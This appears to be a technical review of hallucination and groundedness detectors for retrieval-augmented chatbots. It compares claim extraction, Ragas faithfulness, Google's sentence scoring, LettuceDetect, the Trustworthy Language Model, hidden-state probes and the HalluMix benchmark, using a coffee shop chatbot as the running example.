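| Marked span | the exact text that the user will see | the unsupported words and their positions | LettuceDetect |

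Checking a response by sentence or claim helps a developer find the error. If HHEM gives the shop's whole coffee machine answer a low score, the developer can't tell from the score that free shipping is the problem. But splitting a response can change what its parts mean, and the developer then needs a rule for combining several verdicts into one.

### Sentences that begin with "It"

Suppose one help page reads, "The Barista 200 is our smallest machine and has a two-year warranty." Another reads, "The Barista 300 has a five-year warranty." The chatbot answers, "The Barista 200 is our smallest machine. It has a five-year warranty."

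| Text to check | Does the context support it? |
|---|---|
| the whole response | no, because the Barista 200 has a two-year warranty |
| "It has a five-year warranty." | unclear, because "It" could be either machine |
| "The Barista 200 has a five-year warranty." | no |

A detector that receives only the second sentence could match it with the Barista 300 and wrongly pass it. If the chatbot had correctly written "It has a two-year warranty", the detector might also wrongly flag that sentence, because nothing in its input identifies "It".

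Emery and colleagues suspect that lost references of this kind make sentence-based detectors flag too many long summaries. They suggest including the neighbouring sentences in each check.

Google's service splits the response into sentences itself, so it could use the first sentence to interpret the second. In Google Cloud's documentation, "It was released in 1997" passes when it follows a sentence about *Titanic*. But both supplied facts are about *Titanic*, so the sentence could pass even if the service doesn't work out what "It" means. A developer could test this by adding a fact that *Avatar* was released in 2009 and changing the second sentence to "It was released in 2009." If that sentence passed, the service would probably be matching it with the wrong film.

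Claim extraction tries to solve the problem by rewriting each sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which takes a question and an answer and processes each sentence of the answer in three steps, with neighbouring sentences available as context.

1. A language model removes anything that nobody could verify, such as an opinion.
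2. The model looks for ambiguous words and resolves them if readers would probably agree on the meaning.
3. The model splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

Some sentences stay too ambiguous to check, such as "They will update the policy next year" when nothing shows who "they" are or which policy is meant. Claimify discards such a sentence completely, even if part of it is clear. That makes sense for fact-checking, which needs reliable claims, but a hallucination detector that discarded the sentence without flagging it would let it reach the customer unchecked.

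Metropolitansky and Larson also propose testing a claim for missing context by writing a fuller version and checking whether the verdict changes. If John Smith supports government regulation of electric vehicles on a podcast but opposes it elsewhere, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could get a different verdict once it mentions the podcast. In a RAG system, the developer can score both versions against the same retrieved passages. If "It has a five-year warranty" passes but "The Barista 200 has a five-year warranty" fails, leaving out the product name changed the verdict.

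Modern extractors can do well at rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 still needed the surrounding text to be understood.

### Ragas faithfulness

Ragas calculates its faithfulness score in three steps.

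1. A language model reads the question and the response and lists the claims in the response.
2. A language model decides whether each claim follows from the retrieved contexts.
3. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

In the adapted version from *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026), the first step instructs the model to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". The model also sees the question, so it can turn the answer "Rams" into a statement about the longest field goal. The second step uses only the statement and the context, so a false assumption in the question can't directly serve as evidence.

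An older Ragas example uses `question` instead of the current `user_input`, so code copied from an old tutorial may need new field names. Ragas is also replacing the interface for running the metric and plans to remove the old one in version 1.0. The current field names work in both interfaces.

The documentation's first example shows that the second step can depend on general knowledge. The response gives January 15, 1967 as the date of the first Super Bowl. The context gives the same date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" without using the name "Super Bowl". Ragas scores the response 1.0, which is reasonable only if the judge uses the outside fact that both names refer to the same game.

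Developers can also replace the language model in the second step with HHEM-2.1-Open. This gives HHEM complete claims instead of fragments like "Rams", even though HHEM has no question field. The first step still needs a language model, so the results measure the extractor and HHEM together.

#### Advice, arithmetic and refusals

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found that Ragas can penalize good responses when the context answers only part of a question. The study gave chatbots three-part questions and reference text that often covered only one or two parts. In a good response, the chatbot answers the covered parts and says it can't answer the rest.

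Mohammadi scored 20 hand-labelled responses with Ragas 0.4.3. All 20 scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi judged free of unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the others. A threshold of 1 therefore flagged every response, which matched the hand labels on 15 of the 20. A judge prompt written for the task matched them on 19.

Ragas counted advice, calculations from figures in the text and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. An extractor can turn a refusal into a claim about the assistant, which no help page will support. The shop's chatbot could therefore get a lower score for saying it doesn't know who pays for return shipping.

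This was a small test with one human labeller, and Ragas used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might judge arithmetic and refusals more accurately. Developers can check their own setup by scoring a few correct refusals.

Another library, DeepEval, uses the name "faithfulness" for a more lenient measure. According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), DeepEval penalizes only claims that contradict the context. Answers generated without any context scored 0.978, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 for answers based on retrieved text, because there was nothing for them to contradict. The invented claim that the shop offers free shipping would also pass, since the help pages don't mention shipping costs.

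### How the extractor changes the score

A claim-based score depends on which claims the extractor finds. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *MedScore*, using 300 answers to medical questions. To produce the answers, they had a language model add explanations and sympathetic remarks to doctors' Reddit replies without changing the advice. They ran three extractors on the same answers: FActScore, designed for biographies; VeriScore, which keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable; and their own MedScore.

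| Extractor | Claims per answer | Score against the doctor's reply | Score against GPT-4o's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 80.9% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 93.4% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 94.4% | 81.9% |

Each column uses the same answers and the same model to check the claims, so the differences within a column come from how the claims were extracted. The comparison with the doctor's reply is closer to RAG because the checker has a source text, and its scores differ by up to 13.5 percentage points, enough to move an answer across a threshold. The differences in the last column are much larger because the task was harder: GPT-4o had to judge vague or incomplete claims without a source.

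A higher score doesn't mean an extractor is better. VeriScore found no claims in about 15% of the answers, and Huang and colleagues left those answers out of its average. Its score therefore doesn't measure whether the omitted answers were grounded.

An extractor can also invent a claim. One answer suggested that a doctor might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare. FActScore extracted "The tests are rare", which turns a condition into a fact. A detector could correctly reject this claim and so wrongly flag the answer. In a sample of three answers, the annotators judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39. Huang and colleagues designed MedScore to avoid these faults and also wrote the categories for judging them, so the comparison favours their method.

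Splitting a response into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains a claim about each state. An extractor could go further and produce "California exists". Such trivial claims almost always pass, so they raise the share of supported claims without improving the response.

If the shop's chatbot added three accurate but irrelevant sentences about its coffee machines to its answer, the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 (5/6), even though the free shipping claim would still be unsupported.

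*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when checking claims against web searches. Removing claims irrelevant to the prompt lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that gave long answers. One training method rewarded models for supported claims, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

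Research on fact-checking also gives no simple answer about how finely to split text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the choice affects results but doesn't consistently help every checking model. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence was broader or the verdicts were noisy, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

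#### Claims compared with whole answers

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether listing an answer's claims helps a language model judge it. Four models judged the same answers in two ways: by checking each claim against a reference, and by applying a set of criteria to the whole answer.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were mostly common misconceptions that contradict the reference, the models were 96% to 98% accurate when judging claim by claim and 93% to 97% when judging whole answers. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models. On ASQA, judging whole answers was 7 to 16 points more accurate, but the labels there penalized omissions. A model can't tell what an answer left out from a list of its claims, and the claim prompt didn't mention completeness.

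A groundedness detector shouldn't penalize omissions, so the TruthfulQA result is more relevant to RAG. It suggests a small benefit from checking claims, though the test was easy because every supported answer was an exact copy of the reference. The test also didn't include answers that add a plausible detail, such as free shipping, to an otherwise supported response.

### Google's sentence rules

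Google avoids the need for an extractor by treating each sentence as one claim, with no credit for a partly supported one.

The service does not check sentences that state no facts. It marks "Here is what I found." as not requiring a check, and a response containing only this sentence and a correct one about *Titanic* scores 0.99. If the service had counted the opening sentence as an unsupported claim, the score would probably have been about 0.5. Beginning every answer with "Happy to help!" should therefore lower a chatbot's scores little or not at all.

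The support score "loosely approximates" the fraction of grounded claims. In Google's examples, fully grounded responses score 0.95 or 0.99. The response with the false Brad Pitt credit, which has one of its two sentences grounded, scores 0.54. A score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 5% of the response is false.

This rule makes the score depend on punctuation. The three facts in the Brad Pitt example could appear in one, two or three sentences.

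| How the response states the three facts | Grounded sentences | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron, Pitt and Winslet in one sentence | 0 of 1 | near 0 |
| Cameron in one sentence, Pitt and Winslet in another | 1 of 2 | about 0.5 |
| one sentence each | 2 of 3 | about 0.67 |

Only the middle version comes from Google's documentation. Ideally, a claim extractor would find the same three claims in every version, so each version would score 0.67. Google's score depends on where the sentences end, while the Ragas score depends on the model that extracts the claims.

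Developers can also request a separate score for each sentence, which would show that the problem is in the sentence about the actors. The citation threshold controls how strong the evidence must be before the service cites it. Its default of 0.6 applies only to citations, so developers have to choose a separate pass mark for the support score.

### Span detectors

A span is a continuous piece of text, from a single word to several sentences. Much of the training data for span detectors comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Human annotators marked 14,289 unsupported spans in 17,790 responses from six language models, and about 43% of the responses contained at least one.

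The annotators labeled each span as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. They also marked details that were absent from the source but possibly true, so users of the dataset can decide how to treat them.

In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote that patients should schedule the scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked these words as an evident conflict. Both numbers are in the passage, but they give the recommended range for the scan, not the range for the best pictures.

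Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans. Even when people agree that a response contains an error, they may disagree about which words to mark.

#### How LettuceDetect works

Kovács and Recski trained the first version of LettuceDetect on RAGTruth. It processes an answer in three steps.

1. The software joins the context, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
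2. The model gives each token in the answer a probability of being hallucinated.
3. The software merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

The model reads the whole answer, so it can use an earlier sentence to interpret a pronoun such as "It". The longest RAGTruth example had 2,632 tokens and fit within the model's input limit, but a shop that retrieves many long help pages could exceed that limit.

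LettuceDetect's current model, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, takes the same three inputs but generates a list of unsupported spans. It labels each span as a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition, which yes-or-no detectors don't distinguish.

| RAGTruth results | First version, large model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for whole responses | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| F1 for marked text | 58.9% | 57.4% |

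The current model was better at finding responses with hallucinations but slightly worse at marking the right words. The lower scores for marked text are partly due to differences in where an unsupported span starts and ends. For example, the model's documentation includes the answer "The capital of France is Paris. Its population is 2 million", with a context that gives no population. One code listing marks the whole second sentence as unsupported, and another marks only "2 million".

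Both spans identify the error. But if the correct label were "2 million", marking the whole 28-character sentence would give a precision of 9/28, because only nine characters match. Recall would be 1 and F1 only 0.49. The longer span would be just as useful to a team that only blocks bad responses.

The response field has to contain the exact text the customer will see, because the software finds each span by searching for it in the answer. In the sample code, the search returns the first match, so if "30 days" appears twice and only the second is wrong, the code will highlight the first. If the model misquotes the answer by even one character, the search will find nothing.

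#### Errors that are hard to mark

Some errors come from missing words. Mohammadi describes a source saying that most university programmes require a test score of 6.5, and a response that calls 6.5 "the score needed". The response dropped "most", so no single word is obviously false. A span detector could mark the whole statement, but the marked span would not show that "most" is missing.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2026) uses written descriptions of errors because existing formats can't express every kind of error. The best of the four language models it tested had an F1 of only 0.67. The models often flagged missing details as errors, despite instructions to check only what the answer included. They also struggled with true statements that were absent from the source.

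Program code causes a different problem. The LettuceDetect team tested detectors on 2,015 answers from coding assistants, and MiniCheck flagged every one. They say such errors occur because newly written code doesn't appear literally in the context. HHEM and Lynx also performed close to chance, so changing the unit being checked would probably not help by itself.

### Turning the parts into one verdict

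An operator usually has to block or send the whole response, so it needs a rule for combining the verdicts on individual sentences or claims. The strictest rule flags the response if any sentence fails. The MiniCheck paper uses this rule.

Flagging a response whenever any of its sentences is flagged causes more false alarms as responses get longer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly flags a fully supported response of n sentences is then 1 − 0.95^n.

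| Sentences in a fully supported response | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

In practice, the detector's errors probably aren't independent here either. If it wrongly flags 5% of sentences and each response has ten, the share of responses with at least one false flag could be anywhere from 5%, if all the errors fall in the same responses, to 50%, if no response has more than one. To keep that share at 5% with independent errors, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sentences.

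False alarms can also make response-level recall look better. Suppose one sentence in a ten-sentence response is hallucinated, and the detector catches 80% of such sentences but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The chance of flagging the response is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95^9, or 87%. The extra seven points come from cases where the detector misses the real error but wrongly flags another sentence. The response-level verdict is then correct, but a reviewer who checks the flagged sentence will find no error there.

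#### Choosing a threshold

Another option is to set a minimum share of supported claims. The figures below are for a response with ten claims and again assume a 5% false alarm rate per claim and independent errors.

| Flag the response if its score is | Failed claims needed | False alarms on fully supported responses |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 | 40% |
| below 0.8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| below 0.5 | 6 | almost none |

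The lower thresholds avoid false alarms but also let through real errors. At 0.5, a response could include five invented return rules and still pass, while a one-claim answer fails if that claim is unsupported. A fixed share therefore lets longer responses contain more unsupported claims.

Ravi and colleagues used a Ragas threshold of 0.5, which flags an answer when more than half of its claims lack support. In HalluMix, Emery and colleagues used a threshold of 1, which flags an answer when any claim lacks support. Both benchmarks label an answer a hallucination if even one claim is unsupported, so the threshold of 1 fits their labels better.

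The lenient threshold of 0.5 doesn't explain all of Ragas' poor results in the Lynx paper. Ragas was about 60% accurate on both DROP and FinanceBench, where many answers are a single name or number. Such an answer normally contains one claim, so its score is either 0 or 1, and thresholds of 0.5 and 1 give the same result. The threshold probably mattered more for longer answers, such as those in PubMedQA, where GPT-4o may have changed only one detail.

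Some published results omit the threshold. Kovács and Recski list Ragas with a recall of 44.8% on RAGTruth, compared with 95.0% on HalluMix. The two datasets contain different hallucinations, but different thresholds could also explain part of the gap.

Google's Brad Pitt example shows that the choice can change the verdict on a single response. Emery and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for Google's support score, so this response would pass in their comparison. The Ragas and MiniCheck verdicts below assume that each detector correctly judges every part.

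| Detector and rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google, threshold 0.5 | 0.54 | passes |
| Google, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | flagged |
| Ragas with three claims, threshold 0.5 | 0.67 | passes |
| Ragas with three claims, threshold 1 | 0.67 | flagged |
| MiniCheck, any failed sentence | 1 of 2 fails | flagged |

Google's service correctly identifies the sentence about Brad Pitt as ungrounded and gives it no citation. A benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would still count the response as a hallucination that the service missed.

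## Detectors that need the original prompt or a model's internal states

The detectors described so far work from some combination of context, question and response. Others need the full prompt that produced the response, or the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Most benchmarks store only text, so researchers may have to substitute something for the missing input to test these detectors.

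| Detector | What else it needs | Can stored texts supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Language Model | the original prompt, including the developer's instructions | only if someone saved the whole prompt |
| Probe on the generator's states | access to the model that wrote the response | no, unless researchers can rerun that model |
| Probe on another model's states | an open model to read the texts, plus labelled training examples | yes |

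### The Trustworthy Language Model

The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) comes from Cleanlab, a company that built tools for finding errors in data and AI output. It is a layer of software around an ordinary language model, called the base model. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, TLM combines three kinds of evidence:

- Self-reflection: the base model judges whether the response is correct.
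- Consistency: the base model answers the same prompt several more times, and the software checks whether the new answers contradict the response.
- Token probabilities: the software considers how probable each token was when the model generated it.

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, published an early version that used the first two. It takes five fresh answers and compares each with the response:

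- Agreement with one fresh answer: o = 0.8s + 0.2r
- Confidence in the response: C = 0.7O + 0.3S

Here s is a similarity score from an entailment model, and s is low when the two answers contradict each other, while r is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. O is the average of the five values of o. S is the average of the base model's own ratings, where "correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.

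Suppose the shop's chatbot says return shipping is free. Two fresh answers agree in different words (s = 0.9) and three say the customer pays (s = 0.1), so O is 0.34. If the base model rates the response "correct" once and "not sure" once, S is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.46.

The two parts catch different errors. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, which lowers O. But if a model repeats the same mistake in every answer, only self-reflection can catch it.

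#### What happens with stored responses

TLM can write a response and score it, or score an existing response. Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* says that TLM uses token probabilities only when it writes the response itself. A benchmark of stored responses therefore tests TLM without one of its three components. The scoring also depends on the settings. Cleanlab lists eight fresh answers as the default, but the cheapest preset takes none and uses a simpler form of self-reflection.

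The prompt is harder to replace. Cleanlab tells developers to give TLM the same prompt they gave their own model, including the retrieved context and any standing instructions. Suppose the shop tells its chatbot to reply "Please email our support team" whenever the help pages lack an answer. A customer asks about shipping costs, which the pages don't cover, and the chatbot correctly gives that reply. With the full prompt, TLM's fresh answers should match it. Without the instruction, TLM's base model might guess the costs or say the pages don't cover them, and the correct reply could get a low score.

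Developers can easily lose these instructions. Langfuse, which makes logging software for AI applications, warns that it omits the system prompt from the recorded input by default. Cleanlab's RAG tool accepts a question, context and response without the original prompt. It then fills in a default prompt and still returns a score, so the developer may not notice that the original was missing.

Sardana's benchmark used its own short prompt, which told the model to answer "strictly based on the provided CONTEXT". The altered answers from HaluBench could not have had an original RAG prompt. Sardana also used GPT-4o mini as the base model, so the fresh answers reflect how that model would answer, regardless of who or what wrote the stored response.

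The wording of the prompt may affect which property TLM measures. In Vectara's Berlin example, if the prompt requires answers to come from the context, the model should mostly answer "Berlin", and the response "Paris" would score badly. With a looser prompt, the model might answer "Paris" each time, and the same response would score well.

#### Trustworthiness and groundedness

TLM's main score estimates whether a response is correct, while Cleanlab's RAG tool returns a separate score for groundedness. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives three examples from a fictional company's customer service policy.

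| Response | Trustworthiness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| states the free-shipping rules correctly | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| promises 90 days for returns, though the policy allows 30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| says that most products have warranties, which the policy never mentions | 0.61 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the warranty answer passes on trustworthiness but fails on groundedness. If researchers tested TLM on a benchmark with groundedness labels using its main score, trustworthiness, they would count this answer as a miss, even though TLM also returned a groundedness score below the threshold.

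Researchers also need to record which version they tested. Handshake, a recruitment and AI data company, bought Cleanlab in January 2026 (Northcutt, 2026, *Letter from the CEO*). A newer TLM package runs on the developer's own account with a model provider. To score an existing response, it takes the response and the original arguments of the model call, according to Cleanlab.

### Probes on hidden states

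As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these hidden states, such as whether a response is hallucinated.

Most earlier probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, which may reveal whether the model was relying on the retrieved text or on its training. The developer therefore needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only as an online service don't normally provide. A developer who switches to a different chatbot model also has to train a new probe.

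Other probes use the internal states of a second model as it reads the finished texts, so a shop could use a small open model to check answers from any chatbot. These probes measure how the second model represents the answer, which is not direct evidence of how the chatbot produced it.

#### Grounding Probes

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call the second model an observer. Their method has five steps.

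1. The software joins the context, the question and the response into one text. If the text exceeds 4,096 tokens, the software cuts it from the end, where the response is.
2. The observer reads the text once and generates nothing.
3. The software takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the observer, keeps only those for the response's tokens, and averages them. This produces a single list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.
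4. It rescales these numbers and reduces them to 512 with principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data.
5. A logistic regression multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the response is hallucinated.

The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700. They did this with each of four observer models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1.

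| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked outright | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probes ranked responses better than LettuceDetect did, but had a lower F1 at the default threshold. The combination did best on both measures, although the researchers used the test data to choose its weights. With equal weights, its F1 was 0.804.

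At every layer the researchers tried, averaging over the whole response worked better than using a single token. Without the compression step or stronger regularization, which limits the weights, the probe nearly memorized its training data and did worse on new responses. The observer must run at the numerical precision used in training. When the researchers accidentally ran it at a different precision, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Loading the observer in a more compressed form for a benchmark could cause the same mismatch, and the scores could still look plausible.

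##### Different generators

One probe worked on responses from all six models in RAGTruth. The researchers also retrained the probe without one model's responses and tested it on that model's responses. They estimate that leaving a model out of training lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the drop could be larger for newer models.

The overall AUROC of 0.894 also somewhat overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test responses and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so a detector could do better than chance just by recognizing which model wrote a response. When AUROC was calculated separately for each model's responses, the probe's average was 0.857.

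##### Asking the observer outright

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This lowered AUROC by 0.166 with the largest Qwen model and by 0.470 with Llama, whose AUROC of 0.418 was worse than chance. They conclude that the hidden states contain information that does not appear in the observer's answer.

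The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers wrote only one prompt and did not adjust it for any model, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might narrow the gap. The probe was also trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the observer had no training on the task, so some of the probe's advantage could come from those labels.

#### Proxy analyzers and InterpDetect

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated 18 kinds of features, such as how much each part of the model attends to the source document, instead of averaging hidden states. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, so a much larger reader helped only slightly.

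One of the 18 features is the score from Vectara's HHEM-2.1, so the results don't measure internal states alone. The detectors did worse on the ten-dataset benchmark that Tang and colleagues used for MiniCheck, with balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck-FT5. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to document length, since they cut source documents to 1,200 characters in training and the benchmark's documents average about 3,000. They also report results for each RAGTruth generator, but their data did not record which model wrote each response, so they grouped the responses artificially. Those results can't show whether the method works equally well for every generator.

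*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to calculate two kinds of scores for each sentence of a response. The external context score measures how similar the sentence is to the part of the document that the model attended to most. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the layers thought to store learned facts change the model's next-word predictions. A classifier uses these scores to find hallucinated sentences.

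The researchers tested the classifier on financial answers from two models.

| Detector | F1 on Qwen3-0.6b's own answers | F1 on GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6b's internal scores | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6b, asked outright | 31.5% | 44.8% |

The similar results in the first row suggest that the method can work on another model's answers. They don't rule out a drop in performance, because the two sets contain different answers and may not be equally difficult. The labels came from LettuceDetect and language model judges instead of people, so the classifier may have partly learned to imitate LettuceDetect.

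### SIRIN

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs probes, text-only judges and uncertainty measures on the same examples, so users can compare different uses of one model. On RAGTruth, the probes used Qwen3-4B because the original generators' internal states were unavailable.

| Detector, AUROC on RAGTruth | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
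| Qwen3-4B as a judge, without training | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, without training | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

Like Rathmayr and colleagues, Parchiev and colleagues found that a probe did better than asking the same model directly. But when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labelled examples, its verdicts beat the best probe on every task. The weak results from asking a model directly therefore don't show that its hidden states are generally a better source of verdicts. Because training makes a large difference, a fair comparison should train the judge and the probe on the same labels. Training a probe still takes much less compute, since the language model itself stays unchanged.

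Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty measures out of the RAGTruth comparison. These measures use a model's confidence in its own answer, and the researchers considered a substitute model's confidence a poor guide to the original generator's.

A second test used the generator's own states. Qwen3-4B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, and the best probe on its states did better than the combined uncertainty measures (AUROC 0.784 versus 0.690) but worse than the fine-tuned judge (0.870). The probe score was lower than on RAGTruth, where the states came from a stand-in model, but this doesn't mean that the generator's own states are less useful, because the questions, answers and labels also differ.

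### Whether a stand-in tests the same method

Testing a method with a stand-in model is fair if the method is meant to work with one. Grounding Probes always use an observer model, so RAGTruth's stored texts are sufficient input. The results apply directly to a company that uses the same observer to check a closed chatbot, though the company's documents may be harder than RAGTruth's.

A method designed for the generator's own internal states can work differently when it uses a stand-in model's states. Suppose the shop's chatbot invents free return shipping because many shops in its training data offered it. The chatbot's states might show that it relied on that memory. When Qwen3-4B reads the finished sentence, its states might show that the passages don't support the claim, but they can't show where the chatbot got it. The original method might therefore have caught an error that the stand-in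 version misses.

TLM has a similar problem when its base model did not write the response. A strong base model may catch a weak chatbot's mistake, but the new answers it generates don't measure how uncertain the chatbot was. Changing the base model could change the score for the same prompt and response.

Researchers could measure the effect of using an observer model in place of the generator on part of RAGTruth, because four of its six generators have publicly available weights. If they have the exact prompts, they can run each response back through the model that wrote it and recover nearly the same hidden states. They could then train one probe on those states and another on the observer's, using the same responses and labels. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run this test, so how much detection performance is lost without access to the generator remains unknown.

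Until someone measures that effect, conclusions from a comparison should cover only the setup tested. SIRIN's results support the claim that a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge beats a probe on Qwen3-4B's states on RAGTruth, but the comparison didn't include a probe on the original generators' states, so it doesn't establish that judges beat those probes too.

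## The HalluMix comparison of seven detectors

HalluMix tests seven detectors on one set of examples, but the detectors take different input forms, so its results mix differences between the detectors with effects of converting the examples to those forms. Quotient AI, which made tools for monitoring AI applications, published HalluMix in May 2025, and the company's own detector, Quotient Detections, ranked first. Emery and colleagues chose detectors that a company could realistically deploy, based on model size, cost and speed. *OpenHalDet* describes the seven as mainly "deployment-oriented groundedness or API-style detectors", so the comparison doesn't cover probes or uncertainty measures.

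### Construction

The HalluMix benchmark has about 6,500 examples, drawn in roughly equal shares from three kinds of data. Half of the examples have hallucinated answers. Each example includes a list of text chunks, an answer, a hallucination label and the name of its source dataset. Quotient AI's *Introducing HalluMix* (2025) lists the sources.

| Data | Sources | Supported examples | Hallucinated examples |
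|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI, a hard subset of SNLI, MNLI, RTE, WNLI, All-NLI | hypotheses labelled "entailment" | hypotheses labelled "neutral" or "contradiction" |
| Question answering | SQuAD 2.0, DROP, Dolly, PubMedQA, NarrativeQA | the original answers | answers to other questions, or plausible wrong answers from a language model |
| Summarization | altlex, CNN/DailyMail, DialogSum, XSum, arXiv, GovReport, PubMed | human-written summaries | summaries of an unrelated document |

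The hallucinated examples differ greatly in difficulty. For DROP, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same passage. One passage reports a football game between the Bengals and the Broncos, and the hallucinated response is "The first field goal was by the Ravens." The passage mentions the Ravens, but only as the winners of a different game, so catching the error requires close reading. The hallucinated summaries describe a different document, so a program that only compared vocabulary would probably catch most of them.

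Emery and colleagues wanted a benchmark that did not depend on question answering, because language models also hallucinate in summaries and dialogue. They had a language model expand one-word answers into sentences that made sense without the question, such as "Red" into "The car is red." They also cut each context into chunks of whole sentences and shuffled the chunks, since a search step often returns passages out of their original order.

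The researchers then added ten random chunks from unrelated documents to each supported example. One printed example pairs the response "Final Fantasy was created by Hironobu Sakaguchi" with two chunks about the games and only five unrelated ones, perhaps because the list was shortened for print. The unrelated chunks include a news story about a pet pig and the caption "boy pushing wagon with two pumpkins in it".

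The researchers added no extra chunks to the hallucinated examples, because a random chunk might accidentally support the response. This concern is reasonable, since SNLI's hypotheses are simple statements about photographs. The pumpkin caption, for example, would support "A boy is pushing a wagon" if the two were randomly paired. But such coincidences should be rare, and the researchers could have screened for them instead of leaving one class without noise.

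Some of the supported labels are also uncertain. HalluMix counts human-written summaries as faithful by default, but a journalist may include a fact in a summary that isn't in the article. This is especially likely in XSum because each summary is the opening of a news article and the context is the rest of the article. No detector scored above 0.80 on XSum.

### What each detector received

The table below reproduces Emery and colleagues' list of input requirements and compares it with the developers' documentation. All seven detectors also take the response as input.

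| Detector | Context in HalluMix's table | Question in HalluMix's table | Agreement with the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | list | no | the company's software also takes the user's question |
| Patronus AI Lynx 8B, version 1.1 | single text | yes | agrees |
| Ragas Faithfulness | list | yes | agrees |
| Microsoft Azure | list | optional | agrees, but the task setting matters |
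| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | single text | no | agrees |
| Google check grounding | list | no | agrees |
| Bespoke Labs MiniCheck 7B | list | no | the model compares one document with one sentence |

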